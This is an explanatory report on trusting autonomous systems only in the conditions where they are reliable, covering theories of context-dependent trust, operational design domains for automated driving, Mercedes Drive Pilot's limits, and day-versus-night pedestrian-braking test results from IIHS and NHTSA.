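# Trusting autonomous systems only in the conditions where they are reliable

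## What does it mean to trust a machine only in some conditions?

Conditional trust is the willingness to rely on a system for a given task in some contexts and not in others. For example, a machine that detects people in front of a vehicle might find nearly all of them by day but miss many at night, a weakness that testers look for when they test a car's pedestrian braking in the dark. Someone who knew the machine would say they rely on it in daylight and keep watch themselves after dusk. Asking whether they trust it, without specifying the conditions, has no useful answer. People often talk about each other in this way, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to define conditional trust precisely enough to apply it to machines.

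Trusting a machine too much or too little can do harm. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on why people rely on automatic systems, gives examples of both. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. If a machine works well in some conditions and badly in others, always relying on it or always refusing it will eventually lead to one of these errors.

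### Truster, trustee, task and context

*Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) takes its definition of trust from the cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. The definition has five elements: a truster, a trustee, an act by the trustee, a goal of the truster that the act serves, and the context, or situation, in which the trustee is supposed to act. *Socio-Cognitive Model of Trust*, an encyclopedia article on the same theory, defines a task as the pair of action and goal that one agent delegates to another, which reduces the five elements to four. For the machine above, a driver (truster) trusts a detector (trustee) to find people so that the car can stop in time (task) on a lit street in dry weather (context).

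In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) say that only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust, but the thing it trusts need not have either. Their later handbook chapter, *Trust*, explicitly applies the notion to instruments and technologies. The definition does not require the truster to be human, and researchers on multi-agent systems routinely give one program a trust value for another.

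Reliability is the probability that the system does a stated task correctly in a stated context, and it doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the system. If the detector finds 70 of every 100 people at night, it does so whether the driver believes the figure is 99 or 40. Her trust can rise after she sees an advertisement, even though the machine is the same, and it can stay the same after an engineer fits a better camera if she doesn't hear about it. Trustworthiness is somewhere between reliability and trust, because Cerutti and colleagues define it relative to a particular truster and her goal. A detector that finds 70% of people at night might be good enough for a planner who wants a rough count of pedestrians at a crossing, but far too unreliable for a car that has to brake for each of them.

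Trust is also different from use. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with an intention in between, and other factors can intervene at each step. An operator may trust the automation but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. So a log of when people switched a system on is only indirect evidence of how much they trusted it.

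In its wider sense, a context is a task together with the conditions in which it is done, and a change in either can make trust unwarranted. Cerutti and colleagues point out that you may trust a mechanic to fix your car but not to perform heart surgery on you, which is a different task. Their main example, a sensor whose reports a military analyst has to judge, involves a change in conditions. Most of the sensor's failures come after sandstorms, so a reading taken just after one deserves little belief, even though the sensor's task is the same. The conditions include the state of the system itself, since a dirty lens can do as much harm as fog. A success rate is only meaningful for a given task in given conditions, so anyone who keeps records needs to include both.

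History is the evidence about both parts. The analyst in the example starts from the sensor's past failures and then asks how far that past applies today. Cerutti and colleagues work through four answers:

- Someone has recently maintained the sensor and nothing unusual is going on, so the historical figure stands.
- A sandstorm has just passed, and the analyst has a strong reason to think the reading wrong.
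- The sensor stands in territory that the enemy controls. The enemy may or may not be deceiving it, and the analyst has no idea which.
- The sensor is outside the environmental conditions in which it is known to work well, but the analyst can estimate how much accuracy it loses.

The third case differs from the second because the analyst has no usable evidence in enemy territory, whereas after a sandstorm she has evidence of failure. A low number would therefore misdescribe her position in the third case.

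Cerutti and colleagues object that the obvious approach, keeping a separate rating for each context, gives no help in a new context. They propose measuring how similar the new context is to the old one and discounting the old rating accordingly. This seems right but incomplete, because they assume the similarity measure and leave its construction, probably the hardest part, to future work. For example, a wet road at dusk resembles a dry road at dusk in most respects, but a camera might be reliable on only one of them.

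### Why one overall score misleads

Suppose testers give the detector 900 tasks by day and 100 at night. It succeeds in 891 of the day tasks (99%) and 70 of the night tasks (70%), so its overall score is 96.1%. If a delivery firm then buys the detector and does half of its driving at night, the expected score falls to 84.5%. The detector's success rates by day and by night are the same as before, but a larger share of its tasks are now at night.

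In general, if a fraction *p* of the tasks fall at night, the overall score is 0.99(1 − *p*) + 0.70*p*, or 0.99 − 0.29*p*. Each additional ten percentage points of night tasks lowers the score by 2.9 points. A score published without *p* could therefore belong to many different machines, including a worse one. For example, a second detector could succeed in 98% of day tasks and 60% of night tasks, but be tested on 950 tasks by day and only 50 at night.

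| Case | By day | At night | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector, mostly day tests | 891 of 900 (99%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 96.1% |
| First detector, half the tasks at night | 495 of 500 (99%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 84.5% |
| Second detector, nearly all day tests | 931 of 950 (98%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 96.1% |

The second detector is worse than the first both by day and at night, yet it gets the same score. A few more day tests would raise its score.

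The average is also wrong for any single trip. Of the 39 failures in the original thousand tasks, 30 came from the 100 tasks that testers ran at night. A driver who relies on the 96.1% average expects about 4 failures in 100 tasks, but at night she gets 30, between seven and eight times as many. By day she gets 1, so the average makes her more cautious than she needs to be.

Discounting for context does not fully correct a reliability score pooled across conditions. Cerutti and colleagues let confidence in the present context lower trust below the level that history supports, but never raise it above that level. That caution is sensible for a sensor in a war zone, but applied to a pooled score of 96.1%, the rule would keep trust in the detector below its true daytime reliability of 99%, even during the day. The rule works better if the history comes from favourable conditions, which is a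 reason to split the record by condition before discounting.

Splitting the results by condition makes each figure less certain, because each is based on fewer tasks. The night figure is based on 100 tasks, so it is much less certain than the day figure, which is based on 900. The night figure may also be an average of very different results for lit and unlit roads, but splitting it again would leave even fewer tasks in each group.

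### How closely trust follows the machine

Lee and See describe the match between trust and a machine's capabilities with three properties: calibration, resolution and specificity.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. When trust exceeds capability, Lee and See call it overtrust, which can lead to misuse, where people rely on the automation when they shouldn't. When trust falls short of capability, they call it distrust, which can lead to disuse, as in the paper mills.

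Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. For example, a driver whose trust in the detector drops from 97% to 94% at nightfall has noticed a change, but the detector's capability has dropped about ten times as much.

Specificity comes in two forms. Functional specificity is the extent to which trust attaches to a particular function or mode rather than to the whole system. A driver's trust has little functional specificity if she stops using the car's lane-keeping by day after the detector misses someone in the dark. Temporal specificity is the extent to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Lee and See include in it the adjustment that should occur when a change in the situation changes the automation's capability, so temporal specificity is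 the property closest to conditional trust.

The driver who believes the machine is 96.1% reliable shows why calibration alone is not enough. Her trust equals the machine's average performance over the original thousand tasks, so a researcher who compared only the two averages would call her well calibrated. But she is wrong on every trip, because the machine's reliability is always either 99% or 70%. Her trust has no resolution between those two levels and no temporal specificity, and the fault appears only when someone compares trust with reliability separately for day and night.

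People can still judge how far to trust a system in conditions where they have no record of its performance. Lee and See list three kinds of information that can support trust. Performance is what the automation does now and has done before, which includes a record by condition. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. Someone who has never used a camera-based detector in the dark can still reason that a camera needs light. She can also look up the operational design domain, the maker's declaration of the conditions for which it designed the system. Neither measures how well the detector works in the dark, but both are a better guide than its average performance on sunny afternoons.

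### Trust that need not be a probability

Philosophers have reasons to resist treating trust as an estimate that should equal a success rate, as this report has so far. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022), an undergraduate honours thesis at Stanford University, starts with an English friend of Kearns who had passed his American driving test in a quiet suburb. When Kearns lent him the car, he drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco and nearly hit oncoming traffic. Kearns now lets him drive alone in the neighbourhood, but in the city only with Kearns beside him.

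Most philosophers treat trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B to do X. Kearns argues that three places are not enough, because the truster, trustee and action are the same in the suburb and in the city but the trust is not. He therefore adds context as a fourth place. He uses a second example to challenge theories that treat trust as reliance plus an expectation of goodwill, a view that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. You ask someone to carry an ornate tea kettle to the dining room. Then you ask again, this time with small children running around. You rely on the person both times and never doubt their goodwill, but you should trust them only the first time.

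Kearns's own account of trust has two conditions. First, in context C, A takes an unquestioning attitude to whether B will do X, an idea he adapts from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Second, A makes B's doing X a means to one of A's own ends. The second condition excludes cases that meet the first but don't seem to be trust. For example, a frightened aide may accept without question that a despot will invade a neighbouring country, but it would be odd to say that the aide trusts the despot to do it.

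One objection is that context is unnecessary if actions are fine-grained enough, because "driving in the city at night" is a different action from driving. Kearns replies that his contextual factors are facts about the truster or beliefs the truster holds, not part of what the trustee does, and that a separate place for context is easier to work with. The first reply is fine for beliefs but less convincing for darkness, which is easy to include in the description of the action. The second reply is better for engineers. The success rate for "night driving" equals the success rate for "driving, given night", but giving darkness its own column in the record lets engineers check how it affects braking, parking and lane-keeping.

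Kearns compares trust in a context to conditioning in Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities in light of evidence, but says that trust need not be a conditional probability. One of his reasons is that people trust irrationally. If the colour of B's shirt affects A's trust in B, shirt colour belongs in the context. People also trust without expecting success. For example, parents may lend a teenager the car knowing that he might let them down, because they hope the trust will make him more responsible. Kearns also makes the truster the final judge of whether she trusts, so her trust cannot be incorrect.

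Castelfranchi and Falcone also deny that trust reduces to a probability, for a reason that engineers can use. They build the degree of trust from the truster's certainty about three things:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × performance

Here opportunity means that circumstances allow the trustee to act, ability means that it is competent, and performance means that it will actually do the task. If performance is certain, a detector with a clear view but a poor night camera scores 0.7 (1.0 × 0.7), as does one with an excellent camera but a view that parked vans often block (0.7 × 1.0). The scores are equal, but the first detector needs a new camera and the second needs the vans moved. Multiplying the three factors assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful for machines because heavy rain, for example, can obscure the view and degrade the camera at once.

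The engineering view keeps the four-part relation but bases trust on the probability of success given the task and the conditions, estimated by counting. Kearns describes a version for software agents by the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo, in which one agent divides the number of another's successful actions by the total number of actions the other has taken towards the same or similar goals. On this view, trust can be mistaken because it can differ from the actual success rate. Shirt colour matters only if it changes that rate. The track record, which Kearns counts as part of the context, becomes evidence about how the machine performs in those conditions.

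The two views differ most over conditions that the truster has not noticed. For Kearns, the context of a person's trust cannot include a fact about the trustee that she neither knows nor is affected by. A film of dirt on the detector's lens that nobody has seen does not change the driver's trust. But the detector misses more people, and because the driver's attitude is unquestioning, she has no particular reason to check it.

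## How are the permitted conditions written down?

A driver may not know that rain or roadworks affect an automated vehicle. Manufacturers can tell her through the operational design domain (ODD), which regulators often turn into a legal limit. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These can restrict weather, place or time of day, and they can also require something to be present, such as a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of an automated vehicle that may drive only within one mapped area, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph.

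### The SAE levels

How much a limit matters depends on what the human is doing when the system reaches it. SAE International, an association of engineers, divides driving automation into six levels. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) defines the levels by who performs the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, braking, watching and reacting, but not choosing the destination.

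| Level | Who does the driving |
|---|---|
| 0, no automation | The human |
| 1, driver assistance | The system controls steering or speed, and the human does the rest |
| 2, partial | The system controls steering and speed, and the human watches the road throughout |
| 3, conditional | The system does everything within its ODD, and the human takes over when asked |
| 4, high | The system does everything within its ODD, and stops safely by itself if it can't continue |
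| 5, full | As at Level 4, with no limits on the ODD |

The levels describe the roles the designers intended, whether or not the driver or the system performs them well. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver, as ISO/SAE point out. By the same reasoning, a Level 3 system that often fails is still a Level 3 system. Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians has no level, because the levels cover only systems that drive continuously, and emergency braking intervenes only for a moment.

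A higher automation level doesn't imply a wider domain. A Level 4 shuttle might be confined to one park, while a Level 2 system might work on most roads in the country. The level does affect how serious it is to get a boundary wrong. At Level 2 the driver is supposed to be watching the road, so she has some chance of catching the error, but at Level 3 she may be reading her phone and is less likely to notice it.

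### A common vocabulary for conditions

Terms such as "good weather" mean different things to different people, so engineers have tried to standardise them. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published Khastgir's taxonomy as PAS 1883. It informed the international standard ISO 34503 and since 2025 has been a guide to applying that standard, according to BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025).

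Both taxonomies sort conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and tunnels. Environmental conditions include weather, light, airborne dust and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed. The dirty lens doesn't fit well into any of these. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) puts the vehicle's internal state in an annex, under the separate name "operational design conditions".

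Many of the terms have numbers attached. In Khastgir's taxonomy, day means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light and night means less than 1 lux, with "low-ambient lighting" in between. Rain is light below 2.5 millimetres per hour, moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst beyond that. An entry for an imaginary system, using these bands and two speeds that ISO gives as an example, might read:

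- **Road type:** we allow [motorways]. We do not allow [minor roads, shared space].
- **Light:** we allow [day, above 2,000 lux].
- **Rain:** we allow [no rain, light rain below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over one minute].
- **Speed:** we allow [up to 70 km/h]. In rain, we allow [up to 40 km/h].

The last line is a conditional limit, because the permitted speed depends on the rain. Khastgir notes that a yes-or-no checklist might not capture such dependencies, so the taxonomy also offers a sentence format. ISO 34503 sets requirements for inclusion, exclusion and conditional statements. A fixed grammar of this kind also helps machines read the limits.

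Under both standards, a maker who allows a broad category of conditions allows everything in it, including conditions the maker doesn't mention. An entry that allows "rain", with no number, therefore allows cloudbursts, so a maker whose system can cope only with light rain has to write that limit down. ISO applies the same rule to places, so everything inside a permitted zone belongs to the ODD unless the maker explicitly excludes it.

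This rule is a good way to make manufacturers list the weaknesses they know about, but it helps much less with unknown ones, because a hazard nobody thought of falls inside the permitted domain by default. ISO accepts that, in practice, no ODD definition will cover all the real-world conditions where a system is deployed, which it calls the target operational domain. It asks for fallback manoeuvres when a vehicle leaves its ODD.

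Numbers also leave room for error. Rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres, so Khastgir requires an entry to state the period and area over which the rain was measured. Even then, a car might meet a burst much heavier than the average. For fog, "visibility" describes what human eyes can see, so it applies directly only to sensors that work with visible light. Fog might affect radar much less.

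Khastgir gives a real example from an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The vehicles could run by day or night, in wind up to 15 metres per second and rain up to 10 mm/h. That rain limit falls inside the "heavy" band, so the trial allowed some rain that a ban on heavy rain would have excluded. The trial's checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the version written in sentences permits both without a depth limit. A limit could easily be lost in the same way when a manufacturer's engineers pass the conditions on to its customers.

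### Drive Pilot's permit

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, is an example of these definitions applied on real roads. In June 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made Mercedes the first company allowed to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public in the state (California DMV, 2023). The permit covered highways in five parts of the state, plus Interstate 15 towards Nevada, and set the limits below. The DMV didn't give reasons for these limits, so the last column is inference.

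| Limit | What could check it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highways only, no city or county streets | A map and satellite positioning | Risk to pedestrians and cyclists, and a simpler scene for the machine |
| At most 40 mph | The speedometer | Risk to others, the machine's weakness or missing evidence |
| Daylight only | A clock and a table of sunset times | The machine's weakness or missing evidence |
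| No construction zones | A map if someone keeps it current, otherwise the car's sensors | The machine's weakness and risk to road workers |
| No heavy rain or heavy fog | Sensors, once someone has chosen a threshold | The machine's weakness |
| No flooded roads | Sensors or a person's judgement | The machine's weakness |
| No weather "determined to impact performance" | Judgement | Missing evidence about which weather matters |

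A clock can reliably show whether the sun is up, but not how much light there is. A car in a tunnel at noon is driving in daylight by the clock, but the light there may be below Khastgir's 2,000 lux. Daylight also includes a low sun straight ahead, which can blind a camera.

Unlike the other limits, the limit on weather "determined to impact performance" describes an effect on the machine without specifying which weather causes it. The announcement also leaves open who decides, which could be Mercedes, the car or the driver. The limit is a sensible safety measure because it covers weather that nobody listed. But an outsider can't use it to predict whether the system will be available on a given morning, and can't easily show that Mercedes broke it. Applying it also requires someone to know already how performance varies with the weather, which is what a record of performance by condition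 would have to establish.

Limits also differ in how much warning they give. A driver using Drive Pilot has to be ready to take over within ten seconds of being asked, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). At 40 mph a car covers about 180 metres in that time. The system can predict sunset to the minute and a highway exit to the metre, so it can ask early. It can't predict a bank of fog or a flooded dip in the same way, so the car has to detect it from far enough away. ISO asks for monitoring that forecasts a boundary early enough, but leaves the requirements for that monitoring, a hard problem in its own right, outside its scope.

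ArenaEV reports that Drive Pilot also needed a car in front to follow, so it worked only in heavy traffic. The DMV's announcement doesn't mention this restriction. A permit can therefore cover conditions in which the product won't switch on, and a buyer who read only the permit would expect too much.

### Why is the limit there?

The right response to a limit depends on the reason for it. If the machine has a weakness, better sensors or software can remove it. If evidence is missing, the machine needs testing, though it may already be good enough. If the limit protects other people, even a very good machine might have to keep to it.

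Drive Pilot's top speed shows how hard it is to tell why a limit was set. When Mercedes began selling the system in Germany in 2022, it worked up to 60 km/h, which was also the maximum the United Nations regulation allowed for such systems at the time. German regulators later approved 95 km/h, and Mercedes gave the higher speed to existing cars through a software update without changing any parts, as Dnews' *Η Mercedes* reports, so the hardware can't have been the reason for the original limit. The law was at least part of the reason, and the software or a lack of evidence about higher speeds might have been too.

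The car's hardware seems to have prevented speeds above 95 km/h. auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* reports that the computer lacked the processing power to go even 5 km/h faster. American customers couldn't use the system at 95 km/h because that speed still needed regulatory approval there, according to Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz upgrades ADAS for the 2026 S-Class*. The same product therefore had a top speed of 95 km/h in Germany and about 64 km/h in the United States. The lower American limit could still be reasonable, since road markings, signs and driving habits differ, and success on German motorways is only partial evidence that the system would work on Californian ones.

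BMW has approval for a Level 3 system that drivers can use in the dark, so darkness is not a barrier to Level 3 driving in general. Drive Pilot's daylight limit must come from something more specific, such as the system's cameras, the tests that Mercedes had run or the caution of a particular regulator. The limit therefore may not reflect a weakness in the system, even though it looks like the clearest case of one.

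Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, operated under nearly the reverse of Drive Pilot's conditions. Its 2022 California permit allowed paid driverless rides only at night. This was probably because streets are emptier then, so a failure is less likely to hurt anyone, rather than because Cruise's cars saw better in the dark.

Whether night is safer depends on how many pedestrians the car meets and what share of them it fails to detect. Suppose a car meets 100 pedestrians an hour by day and misses 1% of them, which is one miss an hour. At night it meets only 10 an hour. If it misses 2% of those, it has one miss every five hours, so night is safer even though the car is worse at detecting pedestrians. If it misses 30%, like the detector in the earlier example, it has three misses an hour and night is more dangerous. We can't tell from the permit alone which case applied to Cruise.

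The limits are based on a judgement about the machine's ability, its surroundings and the available evidence, but usually only the limits are published. So someone who sees "daylight only" on one system and "night only" on another can't infer which has the better night vision.

### The pause in January 2026

In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class. According to electrive, the company also planned to drop it from the updated electric EQS. Mercedes cited weak demand and high production costs, and didn't mention a crash or a safety defect. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, quotes a spokesperson who said the company didn't want to offer a system with little benefit to customers. Jacobs adds that Mercedes had ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the system's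 lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers).

Demand seems to have been weak. Jones (2024), in *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S*, found through a public records request that in April 2024 California had 65 of the cars for sale and one had been sold. The subscription cost $2,500 a year.

Much of this is because a driver can use the system only when all the limits are satisfied at once. Suppose an owner spends 40% of her driving time on approved highways, a quarter of that highway time is in slow traffic, and three quarters of that slow-traffic time is in daylight and decent weather. She can then use the system for only 7.5% of her driving, even though each limit is reasonable by itself.

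The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, can be used in more conditions but gives the driver a weaker permission. It works in cities as well as on highways, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road all the time.

Accounts of the company's plans have since differed. In autumn 2026 its chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, told journalists that Drive Pilot had come too early. Perez, in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, took him to mean that Mercedes would skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, which Burzer doesn't expect in a production Mercedes until after 2030. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* disagrees, and is more convincing because it cites other company statements. In June the head of driver assistance had said that Mercedes was not giving up on Level 3, and in October Burzer described a new version as a possible step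 in the coming years. Mercedes intends the new version to work at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather, but has given no date.

### A permission is not a failure rate

An ODD specifies the conditions the maker designed the system for. This matters a great deal at Level 3, where the driver is allowed to stop watching the road in those conditions. But an ODD doesn't include a failure rate. Two companies could publish the sample entry above word for word even if one system failed a hundred times as often as the other.

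Regulators don't necessarily supply a failure rate either. To get a deployment permit in California, a manufacturer has to identify the operational design domain, describe common conditions in which the vehicle can't operate, and certify that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe. The California DMV's list of requirements also includes $5 million of insurance or a bond, but not a failure rate. Mercedes may well have had such figures, but a buyer couldn't find them in the permit.

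ISO 34503 calls for testing inside the operational design domain (ODD), across its boundary and beyond it, for example by checking that the system won't start where it shouldn't. But the standard doesn't cover basic test procedures, so two manufacturers can both follow it and test to very different depths. The tested range may therefore be narrower than the declared ODD, and readers can't tell this from the entry.

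The sharp boundary of an ODD can also mislead. If an ODD bans heavy rain as defined by Khastgir's bands, a system may drive in 7.5 mm/h of rain but not in 7.7 mm/h, though its cameras presumably work about equally well in both. The same ODD allows both 7.5 mm/h of rain and a dry road, though the cameras' performance could differ greatly between them. A planner who treated every permitted condition as equally safe would repeat, on a smaller scale, the mistake of relying on the detector's 96.1% average. The detector's maker could also truthfully declare that the detector was designed for use by day and by night, but this would not make it work any better in the dark.

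## How is reliability measured in each condition?

Researchers must count a system's successes and failures separately for each condition to learn how often it fails within its operational design domain. They can collect data on public-road crashes, which happen in real conditions that nobody controls. They can also control the conditions by staging the same event repeatedly on a test track, but they have time for only a few situations. One organisation has used both methods to study pedestrian emergency braking, which warns a driver about someone ahead and brakes if necessary.

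### Crashes by day and in the dark

In *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, describes a study of nearly 1,500 police-recorded crashes involving many makers' cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years. IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino compared pedestrian crash rates for identical vehicles with and without the braking system, adjusting for headlight quality and for the driver's age, gender and other demographic factors. Vehicles with the system had a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes and a 30% lower rate of pedestrian crashes with injuries.

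For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino also had details of the light, the speed limit and what the vehicle was doing. The effect varied a lot:

| Condition | Odds of a pedestrian crash with the system |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% lower |
| Night, no lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% lower |
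| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No reduction |
| Vehicle turning | No reduction |

The system did as well under street lights as in daylight, so its reliability seems to depend on light rather than the time of day. A record that separated only day from night would have combined lit streets with unlit roads and shown a modest weakness at night. The actual weakness, on unlit roads, is much more serious, because over a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen on such roads at night, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022).

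"No difference" could mean that the system has no effect on unlit roads, or that there were too few crashes to detect one. IIHS's announcement gives no confidence intervals, and splitting 650 crashes by lighting condition probably leaves some small groups. Speed might also explain part of the result, because unlit roads are often fast and the system showed no benefit on fast roads either.

These percentages measure the reduction in crashes, not how often the detector finds people. Cicchino could count only the crashes that happened after the driver, the brakes and the detector had all had a chance to prevent them. A detector could find nearly everyone and still reduce crashes by only 32%, if in the rest the person stepped out too late for any car to stop. The reduction is more useful than a detection rate to someone deciding whether to buy the system, but much less useful to someone who wants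 to know in which conditions the detector finds people.

### The same car on a test track

Track tests can separate the effect of darkness from that of speed. While designing a night rating, IIHS ran its standard daytime pedestrian test on eight small SUVs in full darkness. Excluding one model that used only radar, performance generally fell enough to lower a car's rating from "superior", the top rating, to "advanced" with high beams and "basic" with low beams. The speeds were the same as in the daytime tests, so darkness must have caused much of the decline.

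The results were hard to predict from the equipment. The radar-only Volkswagen Taos did about as well in the dark as in the light, as expected, but it was also the worst performer by day. Two models with cameras and no radar did about as well at night as three models with both. Good headlights didn't clearly help. Because cameras need light, a buyer can guess that a camera-based system will get worse after dusk, but it is hard to guess how much worse, or which of two cars to choose.

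IIHS published its first official night ratings in August 2022. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) describes the method. Testers kept the light around the track below 1 lux, which is also the upper limit for night in Khastgir's taxonomy. They drove at 12 and 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing the road, and at 25 and 37 mph toward one walking along the edge of the lane. They averaged the speed reduction over five runs on dry pavement and repeated the tests with low and high beams.

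| Rating | Vehicles at night, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| Superior | 4 |
| Advanced | 7 |
| Basic | 8 |
| No credit | 4 |

By day, 19 of the same 23 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings. Eight of those 19 dropped to "basic" or "no credit" at night, so a buyer who relied on the daytime rating to judge their performance in the dark would have misjudged about two in five of them. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy at every speed with both low and high beams.

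Newer cars may be better than those in Cicchino's crash data. IIHS noted in 2022 that the best systems in its track tests were too new to appear in that data. Road evidence generally has this problem, because by the time enough crashes have happened to measure a system, its maker may be selling a different one.

### What the dummy was wearing

A night rating covers more than one condition, and the car's performance can vary between them. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports tests of three 2023 car models at 25 mph with an adult dummy. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, much like a road worker's outfit. It crossed the road in darkness and then under two levels of road lighting, the brighter of which was the federally recommended 20 lux.

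The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run but one. The other two cars did much worse. This is how much speed they lost, on average, with low beams:

| Car and road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
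| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips, which people wear so that drivers will see them. IIHS doesn't know why, though the study's author, David Kidd, thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors.

The CR-V had earned an "advanced" night rating, but it hit the dummy in 84% of these runs. In the official test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the score accounts for high beams. When the dummy wore black, the CR-V slowed by 40% with high beams and not at all with low beams. So the rating may have been accurate for the official test's conditions, but most of the clothing trials were outside them. The sample ODD entry above doesn't list pedestrians' clothing, and few people would think to add it.

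The CR-V also did worse with a dummy in white at 20 lux than at 10 lux. The difference could be noise, since IIHS says only that it ran multiple trials. If it is real, it is a problem for the proposal by Cerutti and colleagues to discount a rating by how much a new context differs from an old one. Their method would discount a daylight rating less at 20 lux than at 10 lux, because 20 lux is closer to daylight by any obvious measure.

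### One rating or two?

IIHS gave separate day and night ratings only in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 a car could win the basic IIHS safety award even if it couldn't detect pedestrians in the dark, according to Autoblog (2024). Since 2024 IIHS has combined the day and night tests into one result, and a car must do well on the combined tests to win either IIHS award.

This probably improved cars, because makers could no longer ignore the night test. It also made the headline rating less useful to drivers who want to know whether to watch more carefully after dark. IIHS has chosen to use the rating to push makers to fix weaknesses rather than to show drivers where those weaknesses are.

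The requirement has since become stricter. For 2026, a car needs a "good" pedestrian rating for the top award and at least "acceptable" for the lower one, and the system has to be standard equipment. IIHS (2026) listed 45 vehicles with the top award that March and 18 with the lower one. Many cars now pass, but we can't work out what share of all cars do from this list because it includes only the winners.

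### A legal standard for darkness

The law can require a car to pass a separate test in darkness, however well it performs by day. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. It requires new cars and light trucks to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake automatically for them at up to 45 mph, as National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains. It also requires them to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph.

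Most makers must meet the standard by September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to September 2031, and the deadline for small-volume makers from 2030 to 2032. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests that the change is already final, and Land Line's *NHTSA* reported it that way.

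NHTSA's reason was that, in its preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These results are consistent with the long list of IIHS award winners, because IIHS gives points for slowing down even if the car hits the dummy, while the federal standard requires the car to avoid the collision. A system that cuts the speed of an impact from 37 mph to 10 mph would do well in the IIHS test and fail the federal one.

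The carmakers' association sued in early 2025 to block the standard, and the case is pending. It called the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The association singled out the requirement to stop for vehicles ahead at 62 mph, not the one about pedestrians at night. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous, according to Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. Darkness is hard for the average system, but the Pathfinder's 2022 results show that at least one maker could already handle it at up to 37 mph.

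### Self-driving vehicles at dawn and dusk

Emergency braking only assists a human driver. For vehicles that drive themselves, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) conclude in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* that they are safer than human drivers in most situations, but that their odds of a crash are 5.25 times as high as human drivers' at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning.

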